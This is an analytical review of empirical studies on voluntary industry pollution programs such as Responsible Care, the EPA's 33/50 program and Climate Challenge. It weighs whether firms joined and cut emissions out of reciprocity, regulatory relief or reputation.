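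A program could plausibly improve safety without reducing pollution. As Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue, fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and a company can prevent some accidents by having senior managers pay attention to safety. Workers will help because they are the ones who get hurt. Reducing toxic releases often requires new equipment, and may not be profitable where the law doesn't regulate the chemical. This fits the private-gain explanation, since members did more where it was profitable.

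The slides also suggest peer pressure as a mechanism. Chief executives had to sign reports on their firms' safety, and at quarterly regional meetings the leading executives pressed those who had fallen behind. This may well have worked, but the slides contain no test of it. One possible test is whether a company's accidents fell more when its executive sat in a region with safer companies. Even if they did, an executive who improves to avoid a scolding is responding to a penalty, and might do so without caring whether the others contribute.

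Accidents also matter more to the shared reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms rose after a major industry crisis and fell once the industry had set up Responsible Care. Members may therefore have received much of what they wanted from the program without cutting emissions. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public perception. A fishing village can't protect its fish this way, because overfishing depletes the stock whatever the public is told.

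### Why the leaders put up with laggards

By the late 1990s, some industry leaders were publicly calling the program's performance disappointing. If they were conditional cooperators, we would expect them to have cut back their efforts or left the program.

Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry to compare two explanations for the program's survival. Firms might stay for a benefit that only members receive, such as a better reputation with customers, or to sustain an institution that benefits the whole industry, including non-members. The evidence fitted the second explanation.

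A very large company can have a selfish reason to stay in the program even when other members contribute nothing. Suppose the program is worth $20 million a year to the company, which pays $5 million for its own part and expects the program to collapse if it leaves. It gains $15 million by staying. Ten smaller members may do nothing, and the company will resent them, but staying is still its best choice as long as they don't bring the program down. Expelling them might make things worse, because their accidents would still damage the whole industry's reputation and the leaders would no longer meet them every few months. Lenox adds that a member facing punishment can resign, and that trade associations depend on their members' support.

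The leaders' patience is evidence against reciprocity as the main reason they stayed, but they could have kept their membership and quietly done less. If a core of large companies had been doing most of the program's work, we would expect clear reductions in pollution at some of their plants. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group and found significant reductions in pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of members' plants. The effect also didn't vary with the size of the plant or firm, so it is hard to find the leaders' contribution, at least in pollution.

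The evidence on firms leaving the program is also thin. King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner firms left to avoid being associated with dirtier ones. Firms that left between 1991 and 1996 were, if anything, dirtier than firms that had never joined. But this comparison excluded members that stayed, so it can't show whether cleaner members were more likely to leave. Leaving also meant giving up membership in the trade association, so a firm disillusioned with the program might have stayed anyway.

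Adverse selection occurs when a program attracts the firms it least wants because membership hides their faults. Responsible Care had a disproportionate number of poor performers from the start, though the problem doesn't seem to have grown worse. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than non-members, but they resembled the existing members, and King and Lenox saw no rush of polluters to join.

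They blamed the lack of penalties, and suspected that only well-informed outsiders could impose them. The film industry's trade association, for example, leaves its ratings to an independent board, and a federal regulator backed the nuclear operators' program. An association that enforces its own rules has to punish the firms that pay its dues. The comparison across industries is suggestive at best, because these programs differ in much more than who checks compliance. Responsible Care's change to its own rules provided a better test.

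### What happened when auditors arrived

The association added an optional peer review of members' management systems in 1996, but the review did not examine emissions or legal violations. In 2002 it announced a larger reform. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by then laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Companies had begun to distance themselves from the program because there was nothing left in it to achieve, a reason unrelated to other members' shirking.

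From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor, with first audits due by the end of 2007. Outside audits should help under either explanation of the program's failure, because laggards would find it harder to pretend to comply and conditional cooperators could be more confident that rivals were doing their part. An improvement after 2005 would therefore not have shown which kind of firm the members were, but if neither kind improved, the program must have had some other problem.

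Researchers compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Neither this comparison nor fixed effects for industry and year can rule out that another event affected only members at the same time.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held under several different assumptions, including when the analysis corrected for differences between firms that join the program and firms that don't. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect of certification on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

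The 2013 draft of the emissions study had less clear results. After certification, members' emissions fell by more pounds than those of other plants, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The rate of decline showed no average difference. Any effect appeared mostly in 2009 and 2010, so certification may take years to work, in which case a sample ending in 2010 would miss most of the effect. But those were also years of recession and recovery, when emissions moved with output.

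The draft's sample is also badly suited to finding reciprocity. To keep the two groups distinct, Vidovic and colleagues excluded plants that moved into or out of the program between 1995 and 2010. That is sensible for measuring the effect of an audit, but it removes any company that joined once it could trust the others, or left in disgust before audits began.

The audit criteria probably explain much of the disappointing result. A company has to show that it has a management system in place and is making progress, but the certificate sets no limit on emissions. The company can choose between the program's own standard and a combined one that also satisfies ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues note that two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001 found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others, so audits of management systems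 aren't always useless. But firms in those studies had chosen to seek the certificate, whereas Responsible Care required it of all members. These audits also give a conditional cooperator only limited reassurance, because a rival with a certified system for setting and reviewing targets still chooses the targets itself.

Vidovic and colleagues describe rules that require members to have their headquarters and some of their facilities audited, and to renew their certificates every three years. Members must also disclose environmental information on the association's website. Rivals can therefore see more of each other's performance than they could in 1989, but a company that judges its competitors' effort by their falling emissions may overestimate it. In the 1990s, members' air pollution per employee fell more than four times as fast as nonmembers', even though the program seems to have done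 nothing to reduce it.

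## The 33/50 toxic-release program and regulatory relief

The EPA ran the 33/50 program while also enforcing environmental rules at many of the companies it invited to join. A company could therefore have joined to please its regulator, regardless of what its competitors did. The records are good enough to check whether inspectors treated participants more leniently in return.

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33 percent from 1988 levels by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that participants had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, and that more than 82 percent of them named a specific target. The EPA offered technical help and public recognition, but it could not enforce the pledges.

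The EPA first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, which accounted for more than three quarters of the 1988 total. In July 1991 it invited another 4,534. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had accepted. The acceptance rate fell steeply with each round. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna 2008), a draft of a later article, reports rates of 64 percent in the first group and 15 percent in the second. Of the roughly 5,000 companies invited later, only about 140 joined.

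Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases of the program's 17 chemicals by 59.3 percent, while companies that had not joined cut theirs by 42.9 percent. Companies had reasons to cut releases whether or not they joined. Since 1989 the public had been able to look up each plant's releases. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, companies expected technology standards for all 17 chemicals from 2000. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required the phaseout of two of the 17 because they destroy ozone. The 16-point gap doesn't measure the program's effect, because the participants were much larger companies that might have cut more anyway.

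The 1988 baseline also let companies take credit for reductions they had made before the program began in 1991. In Bi and Khanna's data, releases fell by 29.5 percent between 1988 and 1991. Innes and Sam found little support for critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already nearly met the targets. In their sample, participants had cut releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-participants.

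### Who joined

*The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000) describes two earlier studies that differ on whether legal pressure led companies to join 33/50. Arora and Cason (1996) found that past fines under the Clean Air Act did not affect a company's chance of joining. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that chemical companies were more likely to join if they were potentially liable for cleaning up toxic sites under the Superfund law. In both studies, companies close to final consumers were also more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted a green image.

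Videras and Alberini compared three EPA programs among 218 manufacturers in the Standard & Poor's 500, 56 percent of which took part in 33/50. Companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they were potentially liable for more Superfund sites or had faced more corrective actions under the hazardous-waste law. Past air-pollution fines made no difference to whether they joined Green Lights, a program for installing efficient lighting. Companies seem to have cared more about programs that dealt with the pollution they were in trouble for, and not just about good publicity, which Green Lights could also have given them.

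Publicity also mattered, since companies that published environmental reports joined more often. Companies that spent less on research also joined 33/50 more often, perhaps hoping to learn from the EPA or from other participants, but this result was no longer statistically significant in the fullest model. Selling consumer goods made no clear difference, although the earlier studies had found that it did. Videras and Alberini's data on 33/50 cover 1993 to 1995, when most participants had already joined, so the results partly reflect which companies stayed in the program rather than which chose to join.

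### Inspections as a reward

The EPA described participation in 33/50 as "enforcement neutral" and told companies that joined to expect "no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam tested whether this was true, using data on 319 manufacturing companies and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They estimated four equations, one each for joining, releases, inspections and enforcement actions.

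The analysis of joining uses a slightly larger sample of 325 companies, about half of which joined. Companies were more likely to join if inspectors had visited their plants more often in 1989 and 1990, if they had faced an enforcement action then, or if they had more Superfund involvement. A past enforcement action raised the chance of joining by 12 percentage points. The estimates allow for company size, which matters because the average participant had about 34,000 employees and the average non-participant about 5,000. Companies in states with more Sierra Club members per person also joined more often, and Innes and Sam think these companies wanted to head off lobbying for stricter rules. They found no sign that companies joined to attract green consumers.

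The second equation explains a company's releases, weighted by toxicity. In the program years it has roughly this form:

E_it = a_i + d_t + P_i × (b_1992 + … + b_t) + controls + e_it

Here a_i and d_t are company and year fixed effects, and P_i is 1 for participants and 0 for the rest. Each *b* is an additional change that begins in one year and lasts. The controls include a selection correction that Innes and Sam calculated from the joining equation.

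The estimates of *b* for 1992 to 1995 are −0.348, −0.008, 0.014 and −0.065, in millions of weighted pounds. They add up to a reduction of 0.407 million pounds, or about 45 percent of what the average participant released in 1990. Most of the reduction came in 1992, which is fast for companies only starting to plan new processes, so many may have pledged projects they had already prepared.

The other two equations predict how often inspectors visited a plant and whether it faced an enforcement action, given its earlier releases, earlier violations and other characteristics. The table shows the estimated cumulative effect of participation in each year.

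| Year | Releases, as a share of participants' 1990 average | Number of inspections | Chance of an enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | −39% | +3% | −31% |
| 1993 | −40% | −26% | −18% |
| 1994 | −38% | −16% | −17% |
| 1995 | −45% | −37% | −44% |

By 1995 participants' plants had 37 percent fewer inspections than they would otherwise have had. In a different model, which predicts only whether a plant had any inspection in a given year, the reduction is 26 percent. In the table, the effects on inspections are statistically significant in 1993 and 1995, and the effects on enforcement are significant in 1992 and 1995. On these estimates, inspectors rewarded participants more than their lower releases would explain. The companies with the most to gain from such a reward were more likely to join.

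The 37 percent estimate calls for caution because it depends on the model's adjustments, especially for size. In the raw data, the average number of inspections per plant rose by about the same amount in both groups. Companies inspected unusually often in 1989 and 1990 could also expect fewer inspections later, whether or not they joined. But that decline should have started right away, and inspections didn't fall until 1993. Enforcement actions did fall right away, so the same explanation is harder to rule out for them.

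Regulatory relief can also produce a peer effect without reciprocity. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) cites later evidence that regulators shifted their attention from participants to non-participants. Suppose inspectors make 100 visits a year to 100 companies, and visit participants half as often as the others. When 10 companies have joined, membership saves a company about 0.5 visits a year. When 80 have joined, it saves about 0.8, because the visits that participants avoid fall on the few companies that have not joined. A selfish company would therefore have more reason to join after its rivals had.

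### Whether participation reduced releases

Economists disagree about whether regulators got lower toxic releases in return. Khanna and Damon credited the program with a reduction of less than 19 percent in the chemical industry. According to Innes and Sam, that estimate left out time effects, which matter because releases were falling almost everywhere. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied more industries and found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for time effects and for cuts made before the program began. Their 2012 study also found no effect. But time effects can't fully explain the disagreement, since Innes and Sam included them and still found a reduction of 45 percent.

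The two ozone-depleting chemicals also make the program look more effective than it was, because companies had to give them up anyway. They made up about 14 percent of the listed releases in 1988. According to Bi and Khanna, releases of these two fell by 86 percent during the program, while releases of the other 15 chemicals fell by 40 percent. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left the two out and found that participation reduced releases in some industries but not in most. Bi and Khanna analyzed the two groups separately and found that the program also reduced releases of the other 15.

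Bi and Khanna's main objection to the earlier work was that it treated whole companies as participants, even though companies didn't enroll all their plants. The 1,268 participating companies they could identify owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 took part. Releases at those plants fell about 35 percent a year faster than at others. When Bi and Khanna instead counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, the estimate dropped to about 6 percent. Dilution alone would produce almost exactly this result, because if 1,033 of 5,832 plants improve by 35 percent and the rest don't improve, the average improvement is 6.2 percent. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also found a significant effect that shrank with company-level data.

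This probably explains why some company-level studies found little, but 35 percent a year looks too large. Because the estimate is in logarithms, it implies that after five years an enrolled plant's releases would be 83 percent lower than if the plant had stayed outside the program. That is hard to reconcile with total declines of 59 percent for participating companies and 43 percent for the rest, even allowing for the fact that the regression weights small and large plants equally. Companies also chose which plants to enroll, and would naturally have picked ones where they already expected releases to fall. Bi and Khanna tried to correct for this with instruments that included a plant's earlier releases and the date of the EPA's invitation.

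Their draft also compared early and late joiners. Plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while those that joined later did not cut significantly more than plants outside the program. If the latecomers joined because others were doing their part, we would expect them to have made cuts too. The result fits Bi and Khanna's suspicion that latecomers would shirk, enjoying the program's good reputation without much effort. But many latecomers were also smaller polluters, and all had less time to make changes.

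Some of the early joiners may have shirked as well. Zhang and Khanna argue that joining shields a plant from criticism, so a fairly clean plant can do less to cut its releases, but a dirty plant that does less risks being accused of greenwashing. They estimate that, among plants that joined in 1991, joining cut releases by 55 percent at those above a certain emission level and more than doubled releases at those below it. On average these plants cut releases by about 25 percent, which would hide the shirking. The evidence is fragile because the increase disappears when the sample includes later joiners.

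Participants' releases seem to have stayed lower after the program ended. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. In its simplest model, participation lowered toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by 25 percent during the program, by 33 percent between 1996 and 2004, and by 28 percent between 2005 and 2013. These lasting reductions are weak evidence about motives, since a company that has replaced a toxic solvent has little reason to switch back when inspectors or rivals lose interest.

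The size of the lasting effect is very uncertain. When Hoang and colleagues used the EPA's first invitations as an instrument for participation, the estimated reduction rose to 66 percent during the program and more than 90 percent afterward. A third model gave much smaller reductions, but its instruments failed a standard test. The same invitation method implies that participation eventually cut releases of hundreds of chemicals outside the program by 94 percent. A three- or four-year pledge about 17 chemicals is unlikely to have done that, so the participating plants probably differed from the others in ways the method doesn't account for.

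### Threats and invitations

Metal-finishing companies had a specific rule to worry about, the wastewater limits that the EPA proposed in 1995. At the end of 1997, the agency and the industry's trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program, which set seven goals for 2002, including a 90 percent cut in organic toxic releases. The EPA proposed stricter wastewater limits in 2001 but exempted metal finishers in 2003 because it expected the rule to close half of the industry's job shops.

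Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 members of a voluntary program with 134 other plants. Past penalties and violations didn't predict which plants joined, although they did in 33/50. One possible reason is that an independent center collected members' results and didn't identify individual plants to the EPA, so members had less chance to impress their inspectors. Plants in states with stricter regulation joined more often. In some versions of the model, plants with a larger share of emissions from chemicals under a proposed rule also joined more often.

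Membership in the main trade association raised the chance of joining by 38 percentage points, more than any other factor in the model. Members may have followed each other's example, but the association had also helped create the program and advertised it to them. Membership doesn't seem to have made them work harder. In three of four versions of the analysis, association members cut their air emissions significantly less than other plants.

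Brouhle and colleagues studied air emissions because the same processes pollute both air and water. Over the whole period, joining the program made no significant difference to these emissions. Members at first did no better than other plants, and possibly worse, but they made larger cuts after 1999–2000, as the threat of regulation grew. The timing is consistent with members trying to preempt the rule, although they may also have needed time to learn from the program.

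Brouhle and colleagues give more credit to the threat itself, because plants that reduced the share of their emissions covered by the proposed rule also made the largest cuts overall. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a plant that cuts only covered chemicals lowers both its total emissions and the covered share, whatever its reason for cutting. For example, if a plant releases 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others, cutting the covered ones to 25 pounds lowers its total from 100 pounds to 75 and the covered share from a half to a third.

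Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative lets researchers separate the effect of joining a voluntary program from the effect of a regulator's attention. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to set their own five-year targets and gave them a month to reply. Forty-four joined, as did nine plants that had not been invited. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) compared plants by whether they were on the agency's list and whether they joined.

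Between 2003 and 2012, invited plants cut their air emissions by about 830,000 pounds more than uninvited ones, and joining made no significant further difference. When data for every year are included, the estimated effect of the invitation falls to about 346,000 pounds, and joining adds only about 70,000. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the invitation lowered emissions whether or not a plant joined. Perhaps managers took the invitation as a sign that the state was watching them, and thought that cutting emissions would satisfy it just as well as a pledge would.

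This result may partly be an artifact of how much the invited plants emitted to begin with. It appears when Griffiths and colleagues measure emissions in pounds, but not when they use logarithms, which capture proportional changes. The state invited the largest emitters, which would have cut the most pounds even if every plant had cut its emissions by the same percentage. Average emissions fell by 69 percent among participants and by 63 percent among non-participants, so the two groups were much closer in percentage terms than in pounds.

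Bi and Khanna, like Hoang and colleagues, used the EPA's invitation letters as instruments for participation in 33/50, which assumes that a letter could lower a plant's releases only by getting it to join. If plants also cut releases in response to the letter itself, as they may have done in Ohio, this method attributes those cuts to participation, and the resulting estimates are too high.

### What is left for peers to explain

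The joining models for 33/50 and the Strategic Goals Program leave out what a company's rivals had decided, so they can't measure a peer effect. Even without that information, they predict joining somewhat better than guessing does. In Innes and Sam's 33/50 sample, a blind guess would give each company's actual choice a probability of about 0.50. Judging by the published fit, their simplest model, which uses only regulatory history, releases and industry, gives it a typical probability of 0.62, and their fullest model gives it 0.66. For the metal finishers in the Strategic Goals Program, the full-sample models of Brouhle and colleagues predict about 75 percent of decisions correctly, while assuming that nobody joined would be right 67 percent of the time.

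These models leave much of the variation between companies unexplained. Some of it could come from peers, but it could equally come from managers' convictions or the cost of cutting particular chemicals. Peer influence may also account for some of the variation that the models do explain. Chemical companies joined 33/50 more often than their size and regulatory record would predict, and Innes and Sam's model attributes this to their industry. These companies may have been following each other, or all trying to repair their industry's damaged reputation.

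The broad pattern of joining can be explained without any reaction to peers. Large companies with a record of regulatory trouble joined most often, especially if the EPA approached them first. Acceptance fell in each later round, although more companies had already joined by then. The later rounds went to smaller polluters, so the decline doesn't rule out reciprocity, but there is no sign that early joiners drew in the rest. Most companies would also have found it hard to match their rivals' efforts. Participants came from many industries, and Innes and Sam report that even a researcher had to make an effort to learn their names.

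## Early and late joiners in voluntary climate programs

Late joiners did little in the 33/50 program, but they were mostly smaller polluters from many industries and had less time to act. The Climate Challenge program, which ran in the United States from 1995 to 2000, allows a closer comparison of early and late joiners. All of its members were electric utilities. Most joined on the same day, and the rest joined over the next four years.

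### A program to avoid regulation

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration had failed to get an energy tax through Congress and was considering tradable emission permits. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, report that electric utilities, which produced about 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide (CO2), were particularly worried about new rules. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the voluntary Climate Challenge program to show that such rules were unnecessary. The Department of Energy (DOE) suggested on its website that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation, and that companies might later get credit for early reductions if Congress did impose limits.

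The DOE and the industry's associations signed a general memorandum in 1994, and each utility then negotiated its own agreement. Each utility chose its own target, but it had to reduce, avoid or capture emissions, report its progress every year and discuss it with the DOE. *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009) lists six kinds of pledge, ranging from cutting emissions below their 1990 level to contributing to an industry initiative. According to *DWP, Other Utilities Agree to Cut Harmful Emissions* in the Los Angeles Times, the Los Angeles utility promised to cut its cumulative emissions by 7 million tons by the turn of the century. Its commitments included phasing out fuel oil and promoting electric lawn mowers.

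The DOE did not penalize utilities that missed their targets, and a utility could leave at any time. This makes the program a better setting for studying conditional cooperation than Responsible Care, where a member that quit also had to leave its trade association.

By 2000 utilities had signed 124 agreements, covering about 60 percent of the industry's 1990 output. They apparently signed 106 of these around the time of an official ceremony in March 1995. Only 18 came later: seven at the end of 1995, one in 1996, eight in 1997 and two in 1998. Few utilities therefore followed the early joiners' example, although utilities may have influenced each other during the year of negotiations before the ceremony.

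### Who joined early and who joined late

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 61 percent of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. Sixty-two joined at the ceremony, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. In the first stage of their analysis, they predict each utility's group from its characteristics in the previous year.

The table converts the estimates into odds ratios. An entry of 2.4 means that if one group of utilities has one early joiner for every outsider, a group that differs only in the named characteristic would have 2.4. For characteristics measured on a scale, the entry gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

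| Characteristic | Early joiner rather than outsider | Early rather than late joiner | Late joiner rather than outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-environment votes by the state's members of Congress | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Spending on regulatory cases | 1.3 (significant only at the 10% level) | 1.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Membership in the Edison Electric Institute | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 (not significant) |
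| Among the four largest sellers in a state market | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Earlier investment in air pollution controls | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Early joiners were more visible, had closer ties to the trade association and faced more political pressure than late joiners or firms that never joined. Late joiners were similar to the firms that never joined in these respects, but they had invested less in pollution controls than either of the other groups. They were larger than the firms that never joined and relied less on fossil fuels.

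Membership in the trade association could have led utilities to follow their peers. Delmas and Montes-Sancho point out that members meet regularly and may find it hard to dissent. But the association had helped create the program, and its members knew about the negotiations before other utilities did. They may also have belonged to the association because they already agreed with its policies.

The evidence on state politics is less reliable. Heo and colleagues analyzed 358 power plants and found that plants in states with pro-environment members of Congress were less likely to participate. They suggest that utilities in these states had to spend their money complying with mandatory rules. Their analysis is less suited to explaining who joined, because utilities decided whether to join, but it counts a utility with 20 plants 20 times. Delmas and Montes-Sancho also count most utilities about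 five times, once for each year, although an early joiner decided only once. Unless the standard errors account for this repetition, both sets of results look more certain than they are.

### Whether the early joiners cut their emissions

The second stage explains how many tons of CO2 a utility emitted per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity between 1996 and 2000. It has the form

CO2 rate = η × P(early) + α × P(late) + controls + error

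where P(early) and P(late) are the probabilities from the first stage. Delmas and Montes-Sancho use these predictions instead of actual membership to correct for selection. The controls include the share of electricity from fossil fuels, the age of the generating units and the utility's investment in pollution controls.

In Delmas and Montes-Sancho's preferred model, early joiners had significantly lower emission rates than outsiders (coefficient −0.486, standard error 0.180). Late joiners did not differ significantly from outsiders (0.194, standard error 0.223), and neither did participants as a whole in a separate model that combines them (−0.055, standard error 0.152). Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated substantively and late joiners only symbolically.

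The estimated reduction for early joiners is too large to be believable. Delmas and Montes-Sancho take a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per MWh in 1996, the national average, and calculate that joining early would have cut its emissions to 0.204 tons per MWh by 2000. They call this a decrease of 14.1 percent, but it is a decrease of 70 percent. They appear to have divided the total by five years. Their figure of 1.6 percent for all participants fits this explanation, since the reduction of 0.055 tons per MWh is 8 percent of 0.69, and 8 percent divided by five is 1.6 percent.

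A cut of 70 percent in a few years would have required most utilities to rebuild much of their generating capacity. More likely, early joiners were cleaner to begin with. The model explains the level of emissions, not the change, and its data begin after the early joiners had signed. If every early joiner emitted 0.5 tons per MWh each year from 1996 to 2000 and every outsider emitted 0.9, no utility would have cut its rate over those years, but a model of this kind would still show the 0.4-ton gap as an effect of joining early.

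A fixed-effects model would avoid this problem by comparing each utility only with itself over time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used random effects, which also draw on differences between utilities, after a standard test found no significant difference between the two methods' estimates. That test offers limited reassurance here because a utility's size and association membership change little over five years. Its predicted probability of being an early joiner probably changes little too, which would leave a fixed-effects model with little variation to estimate from.

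The correction for selection has a similar weakness. States whose members of Congress vote for environmental laws also tend to burn less coal, so state politics probably predicts emissions as well as joining. The model controls for the share of electricity from fossil fuels but not for the mix of coal and gas, and coal emits much more CO2 than gas. Productive efficiency also helps predict who joined, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho write that it affects environmental performance.

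The results for late joiners and for participants as a whole are imprecise. The 95 percent range for late joiners runs from about −0.24 to +0.63, so their emission rates could have been a third lower than outsiders' or nearly twice as high. The 21 late joiners also seem too few to have masked the lower emission rates of the 62 early joiners in the combined model. Weighting the two groups' estimates by the number of firms gives an average of about −0.31, a much larger reduction than the combined model's −0.055.

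Heo and colleagues used a better design for measuring reductions, comparing each plant with itself before and after its owner joined, with data from 1990 to 2006. During the program, participants' plants emitted 44 pounds less CO2 per MWh than expected, about 2 percent of the average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of about 5 percent to a rise of about half a percent. Early joiners made up three quarters of the participating utilities in the other study. If they had really cut their emission rates by 70 percent, the average for participants should have fallen by about half.

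The comparison isn't exact. Heo and colleagues studied only plants that burn fossil fuel, so they would miss a utility's shift from coal to nuclear power. They also didn't separate early from late joiners. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and most of the early joiners' apparent advantage probably existed before the program.

Participants' plants did produce about 1 percent less CO2 per unit of fuel energy during the program, which suggests that some switched to cleaner fuels. Heo and colleagues also report that participants' total emissions rose, but they seem to have misread the model. The positive coefficient they cite applies to a plant that generates 1 MWh a year. For a plant of average size, another term cancels it almost exactly.

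An earlier study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) followed 41 utilities during the first two years and also found no effect. Heo and colleagues report that the utilities in that study that pledged the largest cuts increased their emissions more than non-participants did. The sample was small, but this result is another reason not to treat an ambitious pledge as evidence of effort.

### Why late joiners might have done less

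Even if the estimates for late joiners are taken at face value, there are several possible reasons for joining late and doing little.

Late joiners may have shirked because they thought the program would succeed without them. In October 1996 the DOE announced that members had pledged to reduce, avoid or capture more than 44 million tons of carbon by 2000, equal to 45 percent of the cuts that the United States had promised in 1992. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that utilities joining after this announcement could assume their own lack of effort would do no harm. But utilities signed seven of the 18 late agreements in 1995. *Climate challenge electricity utility voluntary actions to reduce greenhouse gas emissions* counts 114 agreements by February 1996, so the single late agreement from that year probably also preceded the announcement. The announcement can therefore explain at most about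 ten of the late agreements.

Some utilities may have joined to avoid standing out. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit organization put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge. Other utilities that had done little could avoid such criticism by signing an agreement with an easy target. This explanation fits the late joiners' low investment in pollution controls and could explain the agreements from 1995. It would also be a peer effect, though these utilities would be following their peers in joining without matching their efforts.

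Late joiners may also have done less because they faced less pressure from state politics and regulators than early joiners did, and so had less reason to prove that voluntary action worked. This could explain their lack of effort but not why they joined, since firms that stayed out faced about the same pressure.

A growing threat of federal limits doesn't seem to explain their timing either. Ten of the late agreements were signed in 1997 and 1998, when members of Congress introduced only seven climate bills, according to C2ES's *Climate Change Activities in the United States* (2004). Members introduced 25 in the next two years and more than 80 in the two after that. The count is a crude measure of the threat because some climate bills would have protected companies that cut emissions early, and because it leaves out the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty negotiated in 1997.

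Conformity probably best explains why late joiners joined when they did and why they made little effort, but none of the studies tested it against the alternatives. Late joiners also had less time to change how they generated electricity, especially those that joined in 1997 or 1998. Some might have met their commitments after 2000.

### Whether the early joiners eased off

The average emissions cut in a program can fall even if no member reduces its effort. Suppose 62 early joiners each cut their emissions by 10 percent, and 21 others then join and cut nothing. The average cut falls from 10 percent to about 7.5 percent, although no firm has reacted to any other.

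In laboratory experiments, by contrast, the same people give less over time in response to what others give. Climate Challenge would have resembled this only if early joiners had reduced their efforts after seeing how little the late joiners did.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho can't show whether this happened, because they modeled the gap between early joiners and outsiders as the same every year. They found that emission rates were higher in 2000 than in 1996, but they estimated a single change for all utilities, including those that hadn't joined.

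The limited evidence points away from decay. Heo and colleagues estimate that participants' plants emitted 44 pounds less CO2 per MWh than expected during the program and 67 pounds less after it, between 2001 and 2006. The later reduction is statistically significant, but the difference between the two periods is small compared with the uncertainty in each. As with 33/50, lasting reductions are weak evidence of whether members stayed committed. If early joiners had made only small cuts, they also had little effort to withdraw.

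Competition would complicate any test for decay. Most utilities had been regional monopolies, but federal rules opened the wholesale market to competitors in 1996, and 24 states let customers choose their supplier by the end of 1999. Heo and colleagues note that this gave utilities a reason to burn more coal, which was cheap. An early joiner that reduced its efforts in 1999 might have been worried about its prices rather than responding to the late joiners.

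Exits would be more informative, as they may be for the net-zero alliances of banks and insurers. But both studies count a utility as a participant in every year after it joined, so they would not show whether it later left.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho ask why early joiners tolerated members that did nothing, and they adopt Lenox's explanation for Responsible Care, which is that early joiners had the most to lose from regulation and that their departure would have attracted attention and might have destroyed the program. The industry's associations continued to support voluntary programs, and in December 2004 the U.S. Department of Energy (2004) announced a new voluntary agreement with them. However, the new agreement is little evidence of how hard individual utilities had worked under the old one.

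### What other climate programs add

Governments often recruit well-known companies first and hope that others will follow. Delmas and Montes-Sancho doubt that this works reliably, because good performance by the first members doesn't guarantee good performance by later ones. They cite an earlier study of WasteWise, an EPA waste-reduction program, in which late joiners also failed to follow up with action. They cite a study of Sustainable Slopes, a program for ski areas, as another case in which looking good was enough to satisfy outsiders.

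Companies can look good by choosing what to report. Power Partners, a group of electricity trade associations, claims that Climate Challenge eliminated 237 million metric tons of CO2 in 2000 alone, well above the 1996 pledge, which was equivalent to about 161 million tons. But NRDC, an environmental group, says the industry's emissions rose by 20 percent despite the reported reductions. Both claims can be true if companies measure reductions against what they say they would otherwise have emitted.

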